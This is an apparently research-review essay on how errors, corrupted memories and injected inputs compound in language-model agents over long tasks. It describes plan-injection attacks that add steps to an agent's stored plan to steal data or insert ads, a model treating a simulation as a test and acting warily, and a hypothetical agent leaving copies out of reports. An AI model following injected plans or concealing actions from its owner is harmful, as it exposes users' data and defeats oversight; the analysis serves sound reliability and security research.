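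An agent can therefore pick up the wrong objective from a record of someone else's actions, even if the record contains no false statement about the goal. This could matter when one agent hands work to another, or when an agent resumes its own work from a log. Training a model to rank its instructions may not be enough to prevent this. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the developer's goal when the user's request conflicted with it, but it was also one of the most likely to inherit drift.

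The size of the effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put a queue of patients in order, most models returned to the goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choices made this easier.

More recent agents seem to keep their goals well when nobody is trying to change them. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built browser games from scratch, which typically took hours and about a thousand calls to the model, with several compactions. A language model reviewed a sample of operations from each quarter of a run and judged whether they still served the task. Over full runs, it judged that 100% of the sampled operations did so for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3.

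Most of Kimi K3's violations were of instructions about how to work, such as writing code when asked only for a plan. On the largest tasks, its score was lowest in the first quarter of the run, so forgetting the instructions is an unlikely explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely near the end of those tasks, but nearly all of its departures still served the goal, usually because the scope had changed with approval.

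These results don't conflict with those of Menon and colleagues, because Bai and colleagues tested newer models on ordinary work and included no messages designed to change the goal. Their scores also depend on the reviewer's judgement of what serves the task. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), nobody has yet established a criterion that separates goal drift from acceptable adaptation. An agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence may look much like one that has misunderstood its orders.

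### A changed objective or a false belief

One could object that a corrupted input rarely changes what an agent is really trying to achieve. The agent with the invoice note may still be trying to do what the owner wants but be wrong about what that is. On this view, the email corrupted a belief, and given that belief, sending the copy is a sensible way to pursue the same goal.

Behaviour alone may not reveal what an agent is trying to achieve, as a model by Everitt and colleagues shows. One of their agents tries to maximise the observed reward. The other tries to maximise the true reward but has only the observed reward as evidence of it. Both can end up in the same corrupt state and stay there. Once independent evidence becomes available, the second agent can learn which readings are wrong and change its behaviour, so that its average regret falls to zero over time, but the first has no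 reason to change.

The same test applies to the invoices. Suppose the owner tells the agent that she never asked for copies to go to the outside address. An agent that had only a false belief should stop sending them, recognise the earlier copies as a mistake, correct its note and tell her which invoices went out. An agent that had adopted sending copies as a goal in itself might continue, find another way to send the information, or leave the copies out of its reports to her.

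If the agent stops but does nothing else, the result is ambiguous, because it may just be obeying the latest message. Giving the agent evidence without an order would be more informative. For example, it could come across an old message in which the owner describes her invoices as confidential. An agent trying to serve her would then have a reason to stop and ask, while one with a separate aim of sending copies would not.

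The test has to rule out other explanations. If the agent stops a behavior this month and resumes it next month, the old note may have come back from memory, or the agent may have the correction in its context and fail to use it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls the second problem state drift and finds it difficult to identify reliably. On one set of cases, a judge from a different model family agreed only modestly with the original judge about which failures qualified (0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

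*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) adds the possibility that the goal is still in the context but the agent has lost track of what it refers to. For example, the agent might remember that the owner forbade sending copies to one address but apply the ban to another.

It helps to ask the agent what the owner wants before it sends the next invoice. If it answers correctly and sends the copy anyway, a false belief about her wishes can't fully explain this. The thinking models in the investment experiment behaved somewhat similarly when they identified the right goal but failed to pursue it. But misunderstanding probably caused some of the drift. GPT-5 mini had trouble following the goal until the researchers stated explicitly that the agent had to use the entire budget, including money already invested in other stocks.

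A false belief is the more likely explanation for the invoice agent, since its only known reason for sending copies is a note about what the owner prefers. The explanation is less clear for the agents that learned from feedback. A general reminder to think independently reduced their bad choices to 51.4%, but a reminder is much weaker evidence than a specific correction. An agent that actually maximises observed reward is the clearest case of a wrong objective, and telling it that the ratings are misleading won't help unless its designers also change what it maximises.

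## How plans preserve and enlarge an error

A plan lets an agent avoid deciding everything again at each step. But the agent also stops reconsidering some questions, and if it answered one of them wrongly, every later step can depend on the mistake.

Plans make errors worse in two ways. First, once an agent commits to a plan, an assumption becomes a premise of every later step, and the agent checks its progress against the plan instead of against the world. Second, when an agent selects among many options, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated, so a false belief that makes an option look good has more influence than one that makes an option look bad.

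### The wrong company

*Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 through a research question about where a certain artist studied. The agent had to identify a company from its founding date and headquarters, then a nu metal band that came from the same city and had an acronym for a name. It then had to find another band's song that mentions one of the company's products, and finally the artist, who had written about the song on a blog.

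On turn 5, the agent decided that the company was Coca-Cola, which is based in Atlanta. The company was actually Bumble Bee Seafoods, in San Diego. By turn 9, the agent had chosen Sevendust as the nu metal band. It then spent more than 30 turns searching for a song about insect food that mentions Coca-Cola. No such song exists, and the agent gave up on turn 47.

The agent could have noticed the mistake much earlier. The question links the company's founding to an 1899 newspaper strike, but the agent had 1892 as Coca-Cola's founding date. Sevendust fits a plan to find a nu metal band from Atlanta, but it doesn't fit the question because its name isn't an acronym.

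A second agent used the same model but also had tools for recording its plan and verified facts, and for clearing its context. It found the answer in 36 turns, with 17 searches instead of 42. Zhu and colleagues credit the recorded facts, because an agent at a dead end can recheck a short list of premises instead of a long transcript. That explanation is plausible, but this example doesn't show it, because the second agent's record contained the right company from the start and so had no false premise to find.

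The better evidence is that the tools raised the share of correct answers from 22.7% to 30.7% on 150 questions of this type, a difference of 12 questions. This result doesn't show how many of those 12 involved recovering from a false premise.

### Vending machine plans

The vending agents that mistook an expected delivery for an actual one then made plans based on the mistake. In the worst run by OpenAI's o3-mini, the agent assumed that goods in transit had arrived and looked for someone to resolve the problem. It later wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended.

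In another run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't worked out how to stock its machine and blamed the poor sales on the location. It looked into permits for a new site and set up meetings about other locations. These steps made sense if the location was the problem, but they could not show it that the machine was empty.

Having too much text in their contexts does not seem to explain why the agents stopped selling. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's context filled up with the day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.17 across nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full.

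The best current models no longer fail in this way. On the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averages about $15,515 after a year, from a starting balance of $500, and the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the test, which now gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. The published results don't show whether these models still misread delivery dates.

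Newer models still make factual mistakes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post by the company that runs the test, says that models "misremember prices all the time". GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, so a model can evidently do well despite some such errors. A wrong price may do less harm than a wrong delivery date because the model can correct it from the supplier's next quote.

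新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes a different kind of commitment. Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth in a simulation of running a vending machine for a year, believed that it was being tested and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as traps. It was right about the test, and the simulation does include suppliers that cheat or close down, but these events were poor evidence of a trap because they also happen in real businesses. The model placed only small orders and missed out on wholesale prices, although the report doesn't establish that its suspicions were the reason.

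### Changing an agent's memory during a task

Whether an agent can find an error in its plan seems to depend on when the error entered. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues altered entries in an agent's memory by hand, during runs that had otherwise succeeded. The memory held the agent's plan and a list of facts it had verified. The agent could reset its context, which removed everything except the original instructions, the question and this memory.

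If the researchers changed the plan just after the agent wrote it, the agent had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict the new version. It adopted that version without objection and followed it to the end.

The agent often noticed when a verified fact was changed several steps after the agent had established it. The search results that had produced the fact were still in the context, so the agent could compare them with the changed version.

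If a fact that the agent had recorded before a reset was changed, the agent never recovered. The fact was still in its memory, but the evidence for it was gone.

Zhu and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they describe errors that survive a reset as undetectable in principle, because the agent could have looked up the fact again. However, it had little encouragement to do so, since its standard instructions after a reset were to trust its memory and avoid repeating completed work.

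The researchers report neither the number of runs nor any rates for this small manual test, so it can't show how often an agent would miss such errors. In separate measurements, one trained agent reset its context 0.28 times per run when it failed and 0.12 times when it succeeded. Zhu and colleagues think that difficulty causes the resets and not the reverse. Even so, agents may discard evidence more often in the runs where they most need to check it.

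### Adding a step to the plan

An attacker can exploit an agent's trust in its own plan. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested "plan injection", in which the attacker adds a step to the agent's stored plan. The attacker is assumed to have write access to the stored plan already, but can't change the user's request or the web pages the agent visits. The results therefore measure the effects of a corrupted plan, not how easily an attacker can corrupt one.

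Patlan and colleagues mainly attacked Agent-E, an open-source web agent with separate components for planning and browsing. After each step, the planner compares the agent's progress with the plan and revises the plan if necessary. They wrote 15 tasks for each of four types of attack and ran every task five times, with GPT-4o as the planner.

| What the attacker wanted | Success with an unrelated step | Success with a step related to the user's task |
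|---|---|---|
| A particular opinion in the answer | 70.7% | 94.7% |
| An advertisement in the answer | not given | 78.7% |
| The user's private data | 0% | 35.6% |
| A false fact in the answer | 0% | 18.7% |

The planner usually rejected steps unrelated to the user's request, which gave some protection. But a relevant step can still be unauthorised. Attempts to steal private data succeeded 35.6% of the time, and this rose to 53.3% when an intermediate step connected the theft to the user's task.

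Opinions were much easier to change than facts. An agent that looks up a country's population will probably find a page that contradicts a false answer, but no web page can settle which product has been the most influential.

In a second test, the researchers tried to steal private data during 45 web tasks from Agent-E and from Browser-use, which chooses one step at a time without a separate planner. They first added two defences to the agents' prompts. These greatly reduced ordinary prompt injection against Agent-E, but the strongest attack on the stored context still succeeded 46% of the time against Agent-E and 63% against Browser-use. Keeping untrusted web text away from the planner wouldn't stop this attack either, because the attacker changes the plan directly.

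GPT-4o is an old model. Patlan and colleagues report early signs that models with stronger reasoning resist better, but they did not test this fully.

### The optimizer's curse

An agent can also go wrong while deciding what to do. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. This is because an option is more likely to come out on top if its estimate is too high.

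The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example, in which three options are all truly worth 0. Each estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The same calculation gives 1.54 for the highest of 10 estimates and 2.51 for the highest of 100. Since every option is worth 0, these figures are also the average overestimates.

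Considering more options can still be worthwhile, because if some really are better than others, a wider search will usually find a better one. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler replaced some faulty simulation results from the original paper but still found that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

To avoid the disappointment, Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what the decision maker expected before making it. Suppose the true values of the options vary around 0 with variance τ², and the estimates have errors with variance σ². The adjustment is then:

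adjusted estimate = estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If both variances are 1, the adjustment halves every estimate.

### Adding one false memory

Now suppose that the options are suppliers, and that the agent's memory contains a false note about a large discount from one of them. The note adds 2 to the agent's estimate of that supplier's value. Every supplier's true value is still 0, and the random errors are the same as before. The table extends Smith and Winkler's example to this case.

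| Number of suppliers | Chance of choosing the promoted supplier without the note | Chance with the note | Average overestimate without the note | Average overestimate with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 87% | 0.85 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 10% | 67% | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 1% | 32% | 2.51 | 2.73 |

With 100 suppliers, random error often raises another supplier's estimate above the promoted supplier's. But a single false note still makes the agent 32 times as likely to choose the promoted supplier.

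More accurate estimates of the other suppliers don't help. If the random errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, an agent with 10 suppliers would choose the promoted one 98% of the time, because the other suppliers' estimates would rarely exceed the promoted supplier's.

The choice does not harm the agent in this example, because all the suppliers are equally good. If the promoted supplier's true value were −1 and the note added 3, the chances of choosing it would be the same, but the agent with 10 suppliers would lose 0.67 on average.

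A false note that makes a supplier look worse would usually do less damage. The agent would probably choose another supplier, which may be almost as good. But the agent might never discover the mistake, because it would have no reason to try the supplier it had rejected.

Halving every estimate would reduce how much the agent overestimates the result, but it wouldn't change the choice, because the promoted supplier would still have the highest estimate. To change the choice, the agent would have to discount estimates from unreliable sources more heavily than the rest. For example, if an estimate from an unverified note has an error variance of 4, the formula divides it by 5 instead of 2. An estimate of 2 from the note becomes 0.4, while a well-supported estimate of 1.5 becomes 0.75, which is now the higher of the two. The agent can only do this if it knows where each estimate came from.

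### Errors in simulated futures

Some agents choose a plan by simulating its results with a world model, a program that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. The planner feeds each prediction back into the model to see where a series of actions might lead. This simulated series is called a rollout. Every prediction after the first starts from a state that may already be wrong.

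Let ε be the largest error the model can make in one step from a correct state, and let K be the most by which one step of the model can magnify a difference between two states. The error after n steps, eₙ, then has a limit:

eₙ ≤ ε + K × eₙ₋₁

Starting from a correct state and applying this repeatedly gives:

eₙ ≤ ε × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

Asadi and colleagues derived a bound of this kind in 2018. After 10 steps, the bound is 10ε if K is 1 and about 26ε if K is 1.2. If K is 0.8, it never exceeds 5ε, because the model shrinks old errors as it adds new ones.

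Suppose a vending agent's model overestimates sales by one can a day. After 30 simulated days, its stock prediction will be 30 cans too low. If the agent counts the stock every five days and starts a new simulation from the result, the error never exceeds five cans.

Janner and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2019 that uses many short rollouts, each starting from a state the agent has actually visited. Short rollouts leave less time for errors to grow, but they can miss later consequences, so the agent needs another way to estimate what happens after the rollout ends.

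Long rollouts also worsen the optimizer's curse, which is that a planner choosing the plan with the highest estimated value tends to choose one its model overestimates. If each step adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 to a plan's estimated value, the total error has a standard deviation of 3 after nine steps. The model then overestimates the best-looking of 10 equally good plans by about 4.6 on average, compared with 1.54 after one step.

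A short rollout can't correct a false starting point. If the agent's memory wrongly lists 100 cans in storage, even a simulation of the next morning will begin with cans that don't exist. Most language-model agents reason about the future in words, without a numerical world model, so these formulas describe them only by analogy. But these agents can also treat a prediction as fact and base the next prediction on it.

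### When planning exposes an error

Planning can also help an agent discover that it is wrong. A plan to restock the machine depends on the goods being in storage. If the second agent reports that they aren't, the first agent has a reason to question the delivery. Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually did, although most of the agents that made this mistake looked for another explanation.

A failure is weaker evidence against an agent's premise if it would be likely even when the premise is true. Suppose the agent in the Coca-Cola example was 95% sure it had the right company, and that a search for an obscure song fails 90% of the time even when the song exists, and always fails if the premise is false. One failed search should then reduce the agent's confidence only slightly, but after 30 independent failures, its confidence should have fallen to about 45%. The agent could have tested the premise with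 far less effort by comparing the company's founding date with the date of the strike.

The agent therefore needs a test whose result would be clearly different if the premise were false. For example, it can check the stock to test whether a delivery has arrived. Looking for a better location wouldn't test this, because the agent could find one whether or not its current machine was empty.

The result also has to come from a source the error hasn't affected. An agent that checks a delivery by rereading its own note will just read the same mistake again. The agents in the memory experiment could catch a false fact when they still had the original search results to compare it with.

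Even after a clear result, an agent that changes its method but keeps the false belief may spend the rest of the task trying new ways to do something impossible. It has to remember which assumption the failed step depended on and be willing to give that assumption up.

Finally, the agent has to run the test before any step that it can't undo. Futurism reported that the supplier GPT-5.1 paid too early had gone out of business. Asking the supplier to confirm the order might have exposed the problem while the agent still had the money.

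## Why errors accumulate in some agents and die out in others

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that language models are bound to go wrong on long outputs because small errors compound. His argument assumes that each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, so a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. If p is 0.99, an agent gets through 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time.

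The same formula makes small improvements look valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to work out how long a task can be before the success rate drops to some level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, the feasible task length H is about 69 steps if the per-step accuracy p is 0.99 and about 693 steps if p is 0.999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

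In the model, every step is equally likely to fail, one failure doesn't affect the chance of another, and a single mistake ruins the task. None of these assumptions holds for real agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash misjudged a delivery in the vending test but later recovered. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the wrong company early in its research task, so more than 30 turns of searching were bound to fail.

### The objection that few steps are critical

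Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most of a model's output has little bearing on whether the whole is correct. They separate k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With n tokens in total:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and other tokens. If 5 out of 100 tokens are key and have an error rate of 1%, while the others have an error rate of 0.01%, the chance of a correct result is about 94%. If all 100 tokens had an error rate of 1%, it would be about 37%.

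Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. If the share of these key tokens stayed at 9% as the text grew, the decay would still be exponential, only slower. For the decay not to be exponential, the number of key tokens (k) has to grow more slowly than the total number of tokens (n), or stop growing, as it might if a long document depends on a limited number of decisions. They offer this as a hypothesis, and describe their model as a synthesis of other people's results that nobody has yet fitted to data.

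The objection also concerns tokens, and one step by an agent can contain hundreds of them, but it fits some agent failures well. In the research task, naming the company was a critical step, and most of the later searches were not. Arbuzov and colleagues add that after a mistake on a key token, language models tend to produce fluent text that is consistent with the mistake. Critical errors may therefore be rarer than the simple model implies, but also harder to get rid of.

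### A recursion for the size of an error

The formula pᵗ records only whether an agent has made a mistake. To see whether errors accumulate, it helps to follow their size. Let e(t) be the distance between the agent's picture of the world and the truth at step t. Then:

e(t+1) = r × e(t) + d

The number r is the proportion of the existing error that carries over to the next step, and d is the new error each step adds. Suppose a vending agent keeps an estimate of its stock, and e is the error in that estimate as a share of the machine's capacity. The agent underestimates its sales by 1% of capacity every day, so d is 0.01.

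| r | Error after 10 days | After 50 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.09 | 26.1 |

If r is 0.9, something corrects a tenth of the error every day. The error levels off at d/(1 − r), or 0.1 machines, where the daily correction equals d, the error added each day. If r is 1, nothing corrects the error, and after 100 days the estimate is off by one machine. If r is above 1, the agent reacts to its existing error in ways that increase it, and the error grows exponentially until it reaches some practical limit.

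The recursion has the same form as the bound on errors in simulated futures, but here r also includes the effect of whatever corrects the agent while it works. Treating r as constant is a simplification, since it can change from one step to the next.

If a fraction r of an error remains after each step and the agent adds no new errors, rᵗ of the original error remains after t steps. Xiao and colleagues planted wrong replies in conversations with Qwen, and the effect faded roughly as if r were 0.78 per turn. A false account number in a database that nobody checks doesn't fade at all, so its r is 1.

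### How randomness shrinks an error

Some programs track a changing situation by keeping a probability for every state it might be in. Exact calculation is often too slow, so they approximate, which introduces small errors. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, proved that under certain assumptions these errors don't pile up, because when two different beliefs pass through the same random process, the difference between them shrinks by a constant factor at each step. They measure this difference by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

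For example, suppose a supplier is either open or closed and has a 10% chance of switching each day. The correct probability that it is open today is 50%, but the agent believes it is 90%. Applying the switching rule to both gives 50% and 82% for the next day, so the gap falls from 40 percentage points to 32, which makes r 0.8. After ten days, the gap is about 4 points.

The agent's mistake matters less after those ten days because the supplier's earlier state has little bearing on its current one, not because the agent has learned anything.

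The example assumes that the agent knows how often the supplier switches and that the switching is random enough to shrink the gap between starting points. If the supplier never changed, the gap would stay at 40 points. Agents typically use persistent memory for facts that rarely change, such as bank account numbers and food allergies, so randomness does little to correct errors in them.

### When a mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar

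In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the agent's errors compound, and that the bound on how much worse it does than the expert grows with the square of the task's length. Errors compound because the agent's actions affect what it sees next. A car that drifts towards the verge will see views of the road that a good driver never recorded, so it has no example to copy and may drift further.

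Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. In a task of 100 steps, it gets about 5 steps wrong on average. In a task of 200 steps, it gets about 19 wrong, nearly four times as many. If the agent instead recovered immediately from each mistake, it would average 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

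The recursion gives the same pattern when r is 1. The error grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the total error over the task grows with the square of the task's length. When r is below 1, the error levels off, and the total eventually grows only in proportion to the length.

The quadratic bound describes a bad case, in which the agent has never learned to recover from its mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger. As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes it, the agent and the expert share control, and the expert labels every situation they reach with the right action. The agent then retrains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. Its training therefore includes the situations that its own mistakes lead to. If the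 expert can recover from a single mistake with little loss in performance, the upper bound on the gap between agent and expert grows roughly in proportion to the task's length.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster et al., 2024) further weakens the pessimistic conclusion by identifying conditions under which an agent can avoid quadratic growth in errors even if it learns only from recorded demonstrations. One condition is that the agent's model can represent the expert's behaviour.

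### Self-conditioning

A language model has a similar problem, because its earlier output is part of its next input. Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in that output cause further errors. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

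Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the independent-step model. Carrying over a wrong total can't explain this drop, because the researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

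To find out why models become less accurate over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied how many were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. With a completely correct history, most models were still less accurate than on turn 1, which suggests that a long context reduces accuracy by itself. The more wrong answers the history contained, the further accuracy fell. They call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

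Larger models were more accurate over long contexts, but not when those contexts contained errors. Given a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect on turn 100. When the history contained mistakes, their accuracy fell like that of the smaller models. This may be because a model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a series of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another.

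Thinking before answering removed the effect of earlier errors on accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned first were about as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. The harness also removed the reasoning from previous turns, which may have reduced the influence of those turns.

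Shortening the context to the most recent turns also let Gemma3 12B keep going for longer before it failed. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest figure. An agent with a more complicated task might lose the user's instructions along with its old mistakes.

Asking models to check their own work was less effective. Gemma3 models did better at first when told to verify the previous total at each turn, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

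The recursion shows why self-conditioning can matter so much. Suppose that the new error at each step has a fixed part, d₀, and a part that rises with the existing error, c × e(t). Then:

e(t+1) = (r + c) × e(t) + d₀

Suppose each step multiplies an agent's existing error by r and adds new error d₀. If r is 0.95 and d₀ is 0.01, the error levels off at 0.2. Self-conditioning, where an agent's earlier errors make later ones more likely, adds c to r. If c is 0.1, the multiplier becomes 1.05 and the error grows exponentially.

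It is harder to tell how often this happens in ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues read existing records of failed runs and judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). These estimates depend on the researchers' judgement, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do.

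### Correcting a corrupted counter

A later experiment found an error that stayed the same size. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by 1, add two numbers and report whether it had seen the record's code before. Without interference, it made no mistakes with the counter in 8,000 steps.

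Serval then added 10 to the counter in one of the model's previous answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value, and 16 to 20 steps later the counter was still exactly 10 too high, so r in the recursion was 1. This isn't very surprising, since the task required the model to carry the previous value forward.

In another version, the harness inserted the correct count before every message. The model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually after one step and never after more than two. The reminder brought r close to 0.

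Serval also tested reminders against a repeated disturbance, a block of irrelevant text before each message. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 when the harness added neutral text of the same length as the reminder, and in none when the harness added the reminder. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 5 never returned to the correct count, and 4 returned to it for at least five steps but later went wrong again.

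In practice, something has to supply the correct value. Serval's harness always had it, but an agent that could get every value from such a source would have little need for a memory.

Useful text can also cause errors. Listing the codes the model had already seen helped it recognise repeats but made the counter fail in every run. A memory system that adds relevant facts to an agent's context might similarly help with one part of a task and disrupt another.

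Self-conditioning also can't explain every late error. The model became worse at recognising repeated codes after step 200, and Serval still found an increase in errors when counting only steps with no earlier mistake in the history. However, that check included only five late errors on each of the two machines. The experiments used one small model, and the results might have been different with thinking enabled.

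### Rewriting a memory many times

An agent's persistent memory can deteriorate even if every experience it records is correct. Many memory systems turn an agent's past work into general lessons and revise them as new work comes in. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), using puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions and had it update its lessons repeatedly.

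The model's accuracy fell to about 54% on 19 puzzles that it had solved perfectly without a memory. Some of this fall may be luck, because a model that happens to solve every puzzle in a set will often do worse on a second attempt. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without a memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after one pass through the material and 38.5% after ten. The selection of puzzles could have raised the first figure, but it can't easily explain the fall between the first pass and the tenth.

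Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of the damage by restricting how the model could update its memory. After 400 updates, they measured its accuracy on puzzles it hadn't seen.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Could see old lessons but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Could add and delete lessons but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Could only add lessons, without seeing old ones | 70.0% |
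| Kept the original solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

With no memory at all, the model scored 38.6%, so the rewritten lessons had lost most of the benefit of the solutions behind them.

The table only weakly supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that rewriting lessons is the most damaging step. Preventing rewriting while leaving the old lessons visible gained 6.8 points, about the same as the standard deviation between runs of the ordinary method. Hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20 points. The model's earlier lessons seem to have misled it as it wrote new ones.

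The harm from showing the model its old lessons depended on how often it updated its memory. When the model processed eight examples at a time, hiding the old lessons made it slightly less accurate. Old lessons can help a model place new material, but with 400 updates it has many more chances to build on a mistake. Larger batches also helped the ordinary method, which scored 59.0% with 32 examples per update.

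Even lessons written without seeing earlier ones did worse than the original solutions, so some information was missing from the start. A lesson can leave out the conditions under which it applies. In a household simulation, for example, lessons about moving an object misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. In the simulated shop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something, and removing that procedure improved its success rate.

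A long context wasn't the main cause. Padding the input to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

More capable models also lost accuracy when they managed their own memories. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without a memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above its score without a memory. These results probably exaggerate the decline, because each test used only 50 puzzles and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true peak (the optimizer's curse).

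Rewriting can also remove an error, as it did in Xiao and colleagues' consolidated memory. In the recursion, each rewrite may lower r for a particular old mistake but also add a new one. The memory improves if the first effect is larger.

### Agents that copy their past work

Keeping the original records is safer only if they are good. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that look up their answers to similar past tasks and use them as examples. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another predicted a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a computer network.

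When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's answer tended to resemble the stored answer. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the agent copied the stored answer. Changing which answers the agents stored gives better evidence.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Car's path | Network attacks |
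|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after an initial set of examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that matched the known solution closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the three agents did worse when they stored every answer than when they stored nothing new, but all three did better when they stored only good answers. The agents reused their work in the same way in both cases, so reuse can spread success as well as error. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o mini, now an old model, though GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed similar trends on the driving task.

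Xiong and colleagues also compared each driving agent with a version that retrieved the same past tasks but saw the correct path for each one. When the agent stored everything, or stored only what a language model approved, it fell further behind this version over time. Its errors became examples for later tasks, and the answers to those tasks went into memory too. With the strict check, the agent gradually caught up.

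Deleting memories based on a poor check can make an agent less accurate. Xiong and colleagues had the agents delete stored answers that had led to bad results in later tasks. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% using the strict check, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% using a language model to assess the results, because the model sometimes discarded useful examples. The strict check relied on known solutions, which an agent doing new work doesn't have.

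### What raises and lowers r

An agent's r depends on the balance between processes that enlarge an existing error and evidence that removes it. Suppose that reusing its own output makes an agent's error 5% larger at each step, and that with probability q the agent replaces its estimate with an accurate reading. On average:

r = (1 − q) × 1.05

With no readings, r is 1.05 and the error grows exponentially. With a reading on one step in ten, r is 0.945, and if d is 0.01 the error levels off at about 0.18. If those readings catch the error only half the time, r rises to 0.9975 and the error levels off at about 4. Occasional readings can therefore keep an error small, but the result is very sensitive to how reliable they are.

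Fresh evidence lowers r only for errors it bears on. Counting stock corrects a false stock figure but not a wrong account number. The same agent can have an r near 0 for something it observes every day and an r of 1 for something it wrote down once and never looked at again.

The more reliably a check rejects the agent's mistakes, the more it lowers r. Comparing answers with known solutions worked well for Xiong and colleagues, but asking a model to check its own total helped little in Sinha and colleagues' test. A second model is a weaker check if it reads the same false record as the first.

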